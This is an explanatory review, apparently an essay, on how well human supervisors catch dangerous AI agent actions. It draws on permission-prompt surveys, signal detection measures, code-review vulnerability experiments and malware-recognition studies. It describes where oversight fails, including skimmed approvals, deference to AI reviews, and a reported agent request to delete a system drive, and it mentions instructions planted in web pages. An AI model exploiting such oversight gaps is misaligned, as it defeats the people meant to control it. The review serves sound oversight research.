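# Does supervisor expertise catch dangerous AI agent actions?

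## What a supervisor does and how catching is measured

An AI agent is a language model working inside software that lets it act. It can run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or operate other programs, then see the results and choose its next step. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, define a software agent as one that plans and acts by itself, using tools, to reach a user's goal. They exclude programs that only complete lines of code. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, note that the surrounding software decides which tools and passwords the agent has and when it must ask for approval, so the same model can be harmless in one setting and able to erase a company's records in another.

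Agents misread requests and make mistakes. Outsiders can also tamper with agents, for example by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Either can lead to a dangerous action, meaning one that would cause serious harm the user did not ask for. A common safeguard is a supervisor, a person who approves, interrupts or reviews what the agent does. Whether an expert does this better than a novice depends on what the supervisor gets to see, what there is to catch, and the supervisor's kind of expertise.

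### Four points of supervision

A supervisor can first catch a mistake when reviewing the agent's plan. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, a setting for the company's coding agent, the agent explores the code and drafts a plan, but edits nothing until the user approves it. Correcting a plan takes little effort, but a plan leaves out detail. "Delete the old log files" reads the same whether the eventual command names the right folder or the wrong one, and Zhu and Cai note that someone approving a high-level plan cannot catch an error at that level of detail. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated a good plan as evidence of good work, but that inference holds only if the agent follows the plan.

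A permission prompt asks the supervisor to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it, so the supervisor can usually read the exact command. The number of prompts depends on the settings. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes modes that range from a manual one, in which the user reviews every action, to one that bypasses permission requests. Supervisors may have to spot one consequential command among hundreds of routine ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. These figures are self-reported, but researchers have also measured low catch rates at permission prompts.

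A supervisor can also interrupt a run. In the same survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. The 17 developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched their agents in real time. I don't think these findings conflict, since a person can occasionally stop an agent without watching it constantly, and those developers mostly gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. But interruption only works if someone is looking at the right moment, and a deletion can take less than a second.

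The last point for supervision is review of the finished result, which 52.3% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues reported doing. The supervisor can take as long as the work needs and run tests. Review suits code that is not yet in use, but it cannot recall a sent email or restore a deleted database. Zhu and Cai describe asking a person after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

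Products can combine these points. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a research system in which the user accepts a plan, can take over during the run, and checks the final answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points in long runs, where nobody could approve every step. These points are chosen by how risky and how reversible an action is. Some developers also set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent may never delete. This is containment, a technical limit on harm that holds whatever the supervisor notices or decides.

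At all four points, the supervisor is usually busy with something else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) stresses that users must pursue their own goal while granting permissions, judging accuracy and foreseeing consequences.

### Four things to catch

Much of the research on catching concerns flaws in code, so it helps to separate those from dangerous actions.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to check short Python functions written by a coding agent. One function was supposed to add up a member's charges, but an accidental defect made it ignore refunds. A tester could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero.

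A security vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and it can exist in a program that does everything its honest users want. For example, a login page may work for every customer but still expose all their records to someone who types a specially crafted string into the name field. Testing the stated requirements often misses such flaws, so the reviewer has to imagine hostile input.

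Malicious code is code that someone wrote to do harm, often while trying to make it look ordinary. The reviewer faces an opponent who has thought about what reviewers look for.

An action can be dangerous even when its code has no bugs. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about an agent that asked to delete the C drive, the main disk of a Windows computer. Deleting files is routine in a scratch folder but can do serious damage on a live system, so the supervisor has to know where the command will run, whether the user's request calls for it, and whether anyone could undo it.

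The categories overlap, as when an agent installs a malicious package, but skill at finding one kind of problem may not carry over to another. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 8% of the hidden defects on one task and 75% on another, though all were accidental defects in short functions. If results vary that much within one category, a good record with bugs is weak evidence that someone can spot a disguised attack or a misdirected deletion.

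### Five kinds of expertise

"Expert" can mean that a person has programmed for many years, knows security, knows the domain of the task, has practice at reviewing, or is familiar with the agent. People often have some of these kinds of expertise without the others.

Years of programming should bring fluency in reading code, and fluency does seem to matter. Dissanayake and colleagues looked at "silent" defects, which are errors that the supplied tests did not reveal. Self-described beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of them, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and self-rated proficiency is not the same as years of work.

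In that experiment, people who often delegated work to AI tools were not detectably better or worse at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did. Familiarity with an agent can help supervisors learn which tasks it tends to get wrong, but it can also make them careless. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

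Security knowledge means knowing how attacks work, for instance that an installation script may download something its name does not suggest. A programmer can work for many years without learning much of it. Domain knowledge means knowing what a correct result looks like. An accountant who knows little Python might spot the missing refund sooner than a programmer who has never reconciled an account. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that even experienced developers deferred to the agent when they worked with unfamiliar material. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit" to them.

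Practice at reviewing is harder to see from outside, because a poor review can involve plenty of activity. Dissanayake and colleagues traced 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. In 65 of them, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. The checks addressed a risk specific to the task in only 40, which was the largest drop at any step. In 35, they produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those the participant did not recognise what the evidence meant.

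People may be able to learn to fix silent defects. The share that participants fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after they had seen their results, though they were no more likely to check. Some of that gain could come from getting used to the experiment. Participants' confidence was no guide to whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the failed attempts with a valid rating, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

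### Catch rate, sensitivity and criterion

The obvious measure of a supervisor is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions they stop. Interpreting it requires the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe actions they wrongly stop, and the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are dangerous.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, relates the catch rate to the false-alarm rate. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for people who check AI output. In this theory, each action gives the supervisor an impression of danger, which can be treated as a score. Dangerous actions score higher on average, but some safe actions score higher than some dangerous ones. The supervisor stops every action that scores above a threshold.

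Two quantities then describe the supervisor. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, which in the terms used here are:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

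c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formulas assume that both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A d' of 0 means the supervisor cannot tell dangerous actions from safe ones. The value of c is positive when the supervisor is reluctant to stop actions and negative when the supervisor is ready to stop them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same convention for AI models that oversee other systems' recommendations.

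Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous. Supervisor A catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones. Since z(80%) is 0.842 and z(10%) is −1.282, A has a d' of about 2.12 and a c of about 0.22. Supervisor B catches 40% and wrongly stops 1%. The z values are −0.253 and −2.326, so B has a d' of about 2.07 and a c of about 1.29. The table also includes a third supervisor, who stops 80% of all actions at random.

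| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B | Random refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1% | 80% |
| Sensitivity d' | 2.12 | 2.07 | 0 |
| Criterion c | 0.22 | 1.29 | −0.84 |
| Dangerous actions stopped, of 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Safe actions stopped, of 995 | about 100 | about 10 | 796 |

A and B distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones almost equally well, but B requires more evidence before stopping an action. If B required less evidence, until 10% of safe actions triggered a false alarm, B would catch about 79% of the dangerous ones. If A required more, until the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, A would catch about 42%. Judged by catch rate alone, A would wrongly seem twice as skilled as B and no more skilled than the random refuser. Training B to recognise dangerous commands would address the wrong problem, because B's lower catch rate comes mostly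 from requiring more evidence.

Overall accuracy is no better as a yardstick. Someone who approves all 1,000 actions is right 99.5% of the time and catches nothing.

The same pattern appears in Dong and colleagues' comparison of two language models on a test of when to call a tool. One model rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples, yet their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on cases that needed a tool and its accuracy on cases that did not.

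*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) discusses the same problem in people whose catch rate falls during a long watch. They may be losing the ability to tell targets from non-targets, in which case false alarms should rise, or becoming more reluctant to respond, in which case false alarms should fall. When false alarms start out near zero, the two explanations cannot be separated. This matters for supervising agents because dangerous actions are rare, and rarity itself can make people miss more of them.

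Five dangerous actions are also far too few to measure how well a supervisor catches them. Each one moves the catch rate by 20 percentage points, and the z function has no finite value at 0% or 100%.

### The value of oversight

Neither d' nor c says whether a supervisor is worth having. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats the reduction of risk as the main objective of human oversight, which suggests a simple definition: the value of oversight is the harm it prevents, minus the cost of false alarms and of the supervisor's time. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out the general calculation, which weights the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability. Compared with having no supervisor, it comes to:

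value per action = (base rate × catch rate × harm of a dangerous action) − (share of safe actions × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm) − cost of the time to check one action

Suppose, with invented prices, that a false alarm costs $5 in delay and that checking an action takes ten seconds of a person who costs $60 an hour, or about $167 for all 1,000 actions. If a dangerous action does $100 of damage, A prevents $400 of harm but causes almost $500 in false alarms, for a net loss of about $265 after the cost of checking. B loses about $17, so checking these actions by hand isn't worthwhile with either. If a dangerous action does $10,000 of damage, A is worth about $39,300 and B about $19,800. At these prices, A is worth more than B once the damage per dangerous action exceeds roughly $224.

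The calculation assumes that stopping an action prevents the harm. But an agent may try another command with the same effect, so a supervisor sometimes has to reject the whole approach, not just one step.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best criterion from the base rate, the observer's sensitivity and the ratio of costs to benefits, so no single level of suspicion is correct in every situation. With 5 dangerous actions in 1,000, A's criterion is best for A if missing a dangerous action does about 125 times as much harm as a false alarm, and B's is best for B if it does about 14 times as much. B's habits might suit an agent working on copies of files that anyone can restore, but they would be much too permissive on a live payment system.

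## Developers looking for vulnerabilities in code review

In code review, a developer reads someone else's change to a program and decides whether to approve it before it goes into use. A person supervising an AI agent makes a similar decision about the agent's work. Researchers can put a known vulnerability into the code and measure the catch rate, which is the share of reviewers who report it.

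In an experiment published in 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist. This suggests that they differed partly in how readily they reported a vulnerability, and not only in how well they could tell real ones from false ones.

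### The same mistake in two forms

Those developers knew they were looking for security problems. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested what developers catch when, as in everyday review, nobody tells them to look for such problems. They recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom reported at least three years of professional experience. Each person reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' vacations, without knowing that the study was about security.

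The code contained one of two vulnerabilities, assigned at random. In one version, the program inserted an employee number supplied by the user directly into a database command. A user could enter a fragment of command language instead of a number and change what the command did, for example making it match every employee. This is called SQL injection. In the other version, the program accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. For example, if a system subtracts requested days from an allowance, a request for minus five days adds five.

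Both vulnerabilities come from trusting user input, and reviewers could spot either from the code they were given. SQL injection is a textbook attack, but the negative-number vulnerability has no famous example. After the first review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and let them look again.

| | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Unchecked number (66 reviewers) |
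|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Of the 146 developers, 60 never found the vulnerability. Braz and colleagues describe SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found in the first review, but that figure compares odds, the number of developers who found it divided by the number who did not. The share of developers who found it was about three times as high.

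The code also contained an ordinary bug. The 76 participants who found it were not detectably more or less likely than the others to find the vulnerability. Developers who are good at spotting logic errors may therefore be no better than average at spotting security problems in the same code.

### Not looking and not being able to see

Warning reviewers that the code contains a vulnerability helps to separate two reasons for missing it. Some reviewers would recognise the problem but aren't looking for it, so the warning may be enough. Others don't recognise it even when they read the vulnerable line, so the warning makes little difference.

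After the warning, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it (46%), but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number found that (13%). So not looking for vulnerabilities explains perhaps half of the misses for the SQL injection, which is a famous attack, but few of those for the unchecked number, which is obscure.

Participants' own explanations only partly fit this. Those who found the SQL injection on the second attempt mostly said they had needed a reminder to think about security, and those who never found it most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience. But those who never found the unchecked number blamed inattention more often than a lack of knowledge, even though they had been warned. Participants gave these explanations after seeing the answer, when it may be easier to believe they had overlooked the problem than that they could not have recognised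 it.

The split is also less clear-cut than the percentages make it look. Everyone got the warning, so no comparison group reviewed the code a second time without it. Three people said they had noticed the SQL injection in the first review but had not been confident enough to report it. For them, the warning lowered how much evidence they needed before reporting it.

### Asking reviewers to think about security

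A second experiment included the comparison group that the first lacked. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 150 people to one of four sets of instructions for reviewing the same 160 lines of Java. The code handled registration for a web service and had two vulnerabilities. If a database error occurred, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

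One group received no special instructions. Another was told to look for security issues and given a definition of a vulnerability. The remaining groups got the same instruction plus a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items chosen to suit this code.

| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (33 reviewers) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
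| Look for security issues (41) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, plus 22-item checklist (35) | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, plus 7-item checklist (41) | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues summarise this as an eightfold increase in the likelihood of detection, but this is again a ratio of odds. Across both vulnerabilities, the catch rate rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half. That is still a very large effect for a sentence or two of instruction, and random assignment makes it much stronger evidence than the earlier warning.

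Only one person found the logged password without being told to look for security issues. That person worked at a bank that sent emails warning about this kind of mistake.

Developers may not realise how seldom they look for vulnerabilities. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 practitioners. Only nine mentioned security when asked which issues they focus on in a review. When asked specifically about security, 111 said they always consider it.

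The checklists added no statistically significant benefit, even the one tailored to the code, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. A checklist might not help much because a reminder to check the encryption method is no use to someone who does not know which methods are broken. One participant with a checklist considered MD5, which is broken, and judged it a good choice.

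Neither experiment measured false alarms on safe code. Every participant reviewed code with at least one vulnerability, so the instruction might have made them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code, readier to report anything suspicious, or both. An instruction that quadruples the catch rate could also lead an agent's supervisor to refuse many safe actions.

### Which reviewers found more

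Both experiments used regression, which estimates the effect of one trait while holding the others constant. The table converts the published coefficients into odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that one step up the answer scale doubled the odds of finding the vulnerability, and 1 means no effect. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Trait reported by the reviewer | 2021: either vulnerability, first review | 2022: logged password | 2022: MD5 |
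|---|---|---|---|
| Years of professional experience | not significant (no figure given) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| How often they review code | 2.6* | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Familiarity with vulnerabilities | 2.6 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Keeping up with security information | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Considering vulnerabilities when writing code | 2.9* | 2.3* | 1.2 |

Years of experience did not predict detection in either experiment. For the logged password, the 95% confidence interval for one step of experience runs from about 0.7 to 1.4, so a large effect is unlikely. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result when 29 developers looked for general quality problems. Its estimate implies that ten more years of programming multiplied the odds of finding a problem by 0.84 (interval roughly 0.55 to 1.3).

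These results don't show that beginners review as well as experts, because everyone in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues had programmed for at least three years, as had most participants in the other two. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners in Python fixed far fewer hidden defects than advanced programmers did. Experience may matter a lot until someone can read code fluently and much less after that.

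Frequent reviewing predicted detection in the 2021 study but not in the 2022 study. The most consistent predictor was a habit of considering vulnerabilities when writing code, which was linked to detection of three of the four vulnerabilities if the 2021 result applies equally to both of that study's versions. That habit probably reflects both knowledge and attention. It is self-reported, and in 2022 participants answered the question after learning what the vulnerabilities were, so someone who had just missed both might well rate their habits less generously.

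The evidence on security knowledge is less clear. In simple comparisons in the 2021 experiment, people who were familiar with vulnerabilities, had taken security courses or kept up to date were more likely to find the SQL injection. None of these traits had a significant effect in the regression, but the estimates are very imprecise. The interval for the effect of familiarity on finding the logged password runs from just under 1 to about 24, which is compatible with no effect or a very large one. Participants' explanations suggest that knowledge matters, especially for MD5, where most people who missed it despite the instruction said they had not known enough.

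### Choosing and training supervisors

These results make years of experience a poor criterion for choosing a supervisor, at least among working programmers. A company that asked for ten years instead of five would learn little about who will catch a dangerous command.

If supervisors miss harms because they aren't looking for them, a company can address this by telling them which kinds to catch and making this an explicit part of their job. This takes little effort, but the effect may not last. Participants did a single review right after reading the instruction, whereas a supervisor might answer hundreds of permission prompts after reading a similar reminder.

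If supervisors can't recognise the danger, reminders mostly won't help. They need to learn how particular attacks and accidents work, or hand the decision to someone who already knows. Braz and colleagues suggest teaching with concrete attack scenarios, because reviewers did much better when they could recognise one. An agent's supervisor might be shown how a harmless-looking cleanup command erased a live database, instead of being told to be careful with deletions.

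The distinction also affects how to test people. A test announced as a security exercise measures what they can catch when they are looking for it, so finding out what they catch in ordinary work requires planting a test there. For the logged password, the catch rates under roughly comparable conditions were 46% when people were looking and 3% in ordinary work, so a company that relied on the announced test could badly overestimate its protection.

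Even the higher figures might not carry over to agents. The reviewers had no more than 160 lines to read, and larger changes take more effort to review. The vulnerabilities were the kind programmers leave by accident, and nobody had tried to make them look harmless. On the other hand, the participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, and people may be more careful with code they will have to maintain.

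### Reviewers with AI help

An AI tool can point reviewers to problems they would not have looked for, but it can also narrow their search. Tufano and colleagues planted 48 quality problems, including logic errors and misleading documentation, in 12 small programs. Developers reviewed some programs on their own, and for others they started from a review written by GPT-4.

Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems whether they worked alone or started from the AI's review. The AI's reviews listed 42% on average, so developers who started from one added very little. They kept most of its comments and concentrated on the lines it had flagged. Across all the reviews, developers working alone commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from the AI's review. Starting from the AI's review did not save developers a significant amount of time.

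GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones would miss fewer problems. Tufano and colleagues also simulated a perfect tool by giving developers a list of every planted problem and presenting it as the AI's work. The developers usually kept the whole list. So a better tool should help the person and the tool together catch more problems, but the person may contribute little beyond accepting the tool's findings. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have finished their own.

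A tool's reputation can also sway people. In *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) asked 72 master's students to judge repairs that automated tools had proposed for vulnerabilities. The researchers then told the students, some of them falsely, that certain tools specialised in security. Significantly more students switched to those tools' repairs, whether or not the repairs were correct.

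Directing reviewers' attention helps when it is directed to the right code. *On the effects of program slicing for vulnerability detection during code inspection* (Papotti, Tuma and Massacci, 2025) reports an experiment in which 236 master's students searched for vulnerable lines in files from Apache Tomcat, a widely used web server. Students who saw only the relevant parts of a file were more likely to find any than students who saw the whole file. However, the researchers had given the software that selected those parts the location of the vulnerability. A real tool has to find the location itself, and if it gets it wrong, it may hide the vulnerability from the reviewer.

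Real tools also raise false alarms. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a study by Steenhoek and colleagues, who observed 17 professional developers using an AI tool to find vulnerabilities in their companies' code. Only 18% of the tool's alerts were useful without significant problems.

More recent work leaves the main question open. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports that developers who use AI assistants seem to put off thinking about security until they review the code. If so, more depends on what reviewers catch. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) examines how explanations affect whether developers follow an AI's recommendation. It notes that researchers would have to include deliberately flawed recommendations to learn whether explanations help people detect wrong ones.

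### Several reviewers

If one reviewer misses most vulnerabilities, a team can add more reviewers. Braz and Bacchelli, citing Edmundson and colleagues, say that finding a vulnerability takes several reviewers, which can make manual review expensive and impractical. The number needed depends on the catch rate, which varied across the later experiments. If each reviewer independently has a probability p of finding a particular vulnerability, the probability that at least one of n reviewers finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

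| Vulnerability and instructions | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Reviewers needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection, no instruction | 65% | 96% | 3 |
| Unchecked number, no instruction | 21% | 51% | 10 |
| Logged password, no instruction | 3% | 9% | 75 |
| Logged password, told to look for security issues | 46% | 85% | 4 |

The figure of 75 is based on a single person's success, so it could be far off. But the comparison still shows that a one-sentence instruction to look for vulnerabilities helps more than adding dozens of reviewers who aren't looking for them.

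Extra reviewers don't help much if they all lack the same knowledge. The formula applies to people drawn at random from a varied group. Reviewers who took the same course and have worked on the same systems will tend to miss the same vulnerabilities, so adding a reviewer with a different background probably helps more than adding one with a longer career. Reviewers are also less independent if they read each other's comments first or all start from the same AI review.

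Adding reviewers also increases false alarms. If any reviewer can block an action, and each wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, three independent reviewers will block 27% of safe actions and ten will block 65%. Requiring two reviewers to agree before blocking would block fewer safe actions, but it would also let through any dangerous action that only one reviewer recognised.

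## Novices and experts telling malware from safe software

Some of the code reviewers missed vulnerabilities because they weren't looking for them. This problem mostly doesn't arise in experiments on recognising malware, which is software made to do harm, because participants know that each program may be malicious and their whole task is to judge it. The results therefore depend mostly on how well people can tell malicious programs from safe ones.

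### Buying evidence in a game

In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023), 72 novices and 38 experts played an online game in which they judged whether 20 Windows programs were malicious; 11 were. The novices were students and beginners at hacking competitions who knew some malware analysis but had never worked in it. The experts came from security companies and research and had between one and more than ten years of experience.

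Players began with a blank report on each program. They could request up to 15 pieces of information, such as who had signed the program, or which files it opened and which servers it contacted when it ran on an isolated test machine. A correct answer earned 20 points minus one for each piece requested, and a wrong answer earned nothing, so players had reason to stop requesting information once they felt sure. They had an hour for all 20 programs.

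| Average per player | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 20 | 16.1 | 13.7 |
| Malicious programs called safe, of 11 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Safe programs called malicious, of 9 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Catch rate | 85% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 26% | 43% |
| Sensitivity d' | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| Criterion c | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| Minutes for the whole game | 29 | 44 |
| Pieces of information, all programs | 82.0 | 81.7 |

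The rates, d' and c are calculated from the average numbers of errors. The novices' values are approximate because their published errors add up to slightly more than their score implies.

Experts were about twice as sensitive as novices to the difference between malware and safe software, and they took two thirds as long. The two groups had nearly the same criterion, meaning they were about equally inclined to call a program malware, so the experts' advantage didn't come just from being more suspicious or more trusting.

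Aonzo and colleagues found no significant correlation between years of experience and results. They presumably tested this among the experts only, since the novices all had zero years of experience and did worse, which would probably have produced a correlation. The finding fits those from code review, but it is weak evidence. The five experts with more than ten years of experience made 2.4 mistakes on average, compared with 4.0 for all experts, so a larger group might have shown an effect.

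Experts were also harder to mislead. Four of the reports included verdicts from antivirus programs, and in two reports those verdicts were wrong. Five antivirus programs had flagged WinDirStat, a harmless tool that shows what is filling up a disk. Among players who looked at the verdicts, only 20 of 61 novices (33%) still called it safe, compared with 23 of 28 experts (82%). WinDirStat reads many files, as ransomware does, but the report showed that it never wrote to any. When the antivirus verdicts wrongly cleared a piece of spyware, all 28 experts who looked at them still recognised it, as did 49 of 61 novices (80%). A novice supervising an agent alongside an automated check might therefore repeat many of the check's mistakes, especially false alarms.

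Most experts misjudged the same three programs, though, so a second expert might not have caught the mistakes. One program was a harmless tool that opened websites with keyboard shortcuts, so it had to intercept keystrokes, as some spyware does. Novices did better than experts on two of the three, probably because the novices were guessing while the experts followed the same misleading clues.

Experts were also not much better than novices at knowing when they were wrong, as 49% of experts and 54% of novices got more answers wrong than they said they were unsure of.

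### The evidence needed to call a program safe

One clear sign of harm, such as a program encrypting someone's documents, can be enough to call it malicious, but no single sign shows that a program is safe, so an analyst has to think of the ways it could do harm and rule them out. Aonzo and colleagues suggest that novices had so much trouble with safe programs because they had learned to spot signs of harm, but not to establish that there were none. They also report that experts gathered more evidence on safe programs than on malicious ones, as one would expect if experts routinely rule out possible harms.

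The reasoning is plausible, but the data behind that finding are poor. Aonzo and colleagues counted evidence only for misjudged programs. Experts who misjudged a safe program had called it malicious, so the count can't show how much evidence they wanted before calling a program safe. The averages were 17.4 pieces for safe programs and 14.8 for malicious ones. The game offered only 15 pieces per program, so these are probably totals over several programs. Experts misjudged more safe programs than malicious ones, so the amount per program may have been no higher for the safe ones. The published test statistic (t = −0.6) is also much too close to zero for the reported significance level.

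Over the whole game, experts and novices bought almost exactly the same amount of information, about four pieces per program. They also preferred the same kinds, such as network connections and antivirus verdicts. Experts spent an average of 11 seconds on each piece, and novices spent 20. So the game mainly shows that experts interpret evidence better and faster. It was a poor test of whether they gather more, because players gave up a point for each piece and a menu showed everyone the options.

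### Judging real programs on a laptop

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I'm regretting that I hit run*, tested 36 people without such a menu. Twelve had little technical background (basic), 12 had a background in computing but not security (intermediate), and 12 were security professionals or researchers (advanced). Each person got a Windows laptop on which fictitious colleagues sent them six programs in each of two sessions. They had to decide whether each program was legitimate, and could search online, install it and run it.

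Three programs in each session were real malware. One was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files. Another gave an outsider control of the computer. The third was a cryptominer, which uses the computer's processor to earn cryptocurrency for someone else. It came inside a convincing installer for ordinary software. In the second session, participants also had a tool that listed each running program's processor use, the files it opened, the countries it connected to and its verified publisher.

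| | First session, no tool | Second session, with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, basic group | 67% | 79% |
| Correct verdicts, intermediate group | 76% | 79% |
| Correct verdicts, advanced group | 82% | 82% |
| Catch rate, everyone | 88% | 94% |
| False-alarm rate, everyone | 38% | 34% |

The University of Waterloo's *You’re better at spotting malware than you think* (2025) reports that users identified malware with 75% accuracy in the first session. This figure is the share of all programs, including safe ones, that they judged correctly. They caught more than 75% of the malware, but they also mistook more than a third of the safe programs for malware.

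The basic group improved most in the second session, giving nine more correct verdicts out of 72. Four of those nine were for the cryptominer, which five of the group's 12 people recognised in the first session and nine in the second. The advanced group did not improve. But the session with the tool always came second, so the basic group may have improved partly through practice. The safe programs also differed between sessions, and Lit and colleagues do not test whether the gain is statistically significant.

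Participants' behavior without the tool, more than the game, suggests that experts habitually gather evidence. Intermediate and advanced participants looked for a program's digital signature, whereas most basic participants only came across it. The more technical groups used Windows' task manager to see how hard the processor was working, while basic participants listened to the fan. Seven advanced participants uploaded programs to online malware scanners, but no basic participants did. The tool probably helped the basic group most because it showed them information that the others already knew how to find.

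Participants did not always understand the information they had. One basic participant asked what "21 CPU %" was, and some participants took a shield on a program's icon as a sign of security, when it means that the program will ask for administrator rights. Experience could also mislead participants. When advanced participants wrongly judged safe software to be malware in the first session, they most often relied on prior knowledge, such as a bad experience with a program of a similar name.

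Many of the catches would have come too late to prevent harm. Participants could run a program before giving their verdict, and its behaviour after launch was the most common kind of clue that led them to recognise malware. In the first session, they noticed what the ransomware was doing to their files only after it had started. For someone answering an agent's permission prompt, running the program would itself be the dangerous action. The catch rates of 88% and 94% include malware that participants recognised only after running it, and would probably have been lower if participants had had to decide beforehand.

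### Human experts compared with AI

When analysts can't tell from a program's behaviour whether it is malware, they turn to reverse engineering, which means working out what the program does from its compiled form, without the source code. The work is slow and depends heavily on skill.

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, asked 24 experts and 24 novices to reverse engineer two small programs. Each person had help from an AI model on one of the two, chosen at random. Without help, experts earned an average of 4.79 out of 8 points for understanding and novices 3.12. With the model's help, novices nearly doubled their points per minute and were no longer detectably slower than experts, who gained little. The laptop study found the same pattern, but practice is a much less likely explanation here because the help was assigned at random.

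The AI models in that experiment only assisted people. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) later tested nine models working alone on the same two programs. The study scored understanding out of 7 and ranked the 48 people by points per minute.

| Average score, of 7 | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
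| Bottom 10 people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 | 6.6 to 6.8 | 6.0 to 6.2 |
| The other six models | 0 to 3.6 | 2.0 to 3.4 |

The three best models matched the top people and took about 11 minutes per program, while those people took 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second. Returning to functions they had already read made up 86% of the top people's function views in the first program and 77% in the second, compared with 8% and 6% for the three models, which covered about as much of each program. People seem to come to understand a program by rereading its code, but an AI model can reach the same understanding without doing so.

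This does not show that AI matches experts at recognising malware, because neither program was malware and nobody had disguised how they worked. Both had also been public before some of the models were trained, so those models may have seen the source code. Microsoft's *Project Ire*, an AI agent that reverse engineers a file and decides whether it is malicious, is closer to the task. In early tests on Windows drivers, it caught 83% of the malicious files, and 98% of the files it flagged were malicious. On files that would normally go to skilled reverse engineers, it caught only about 26% of the malware, though 89% of its alerts were correct, according to ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent that can detect and reverse engineer*. Neither source gives a human score on the same files.

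An AI explanation may already be a good substitute for a supervisor's ability to read compiled code, at least with small programs. But the supervisor would still have to judge whether running the program fits what the user wanted.

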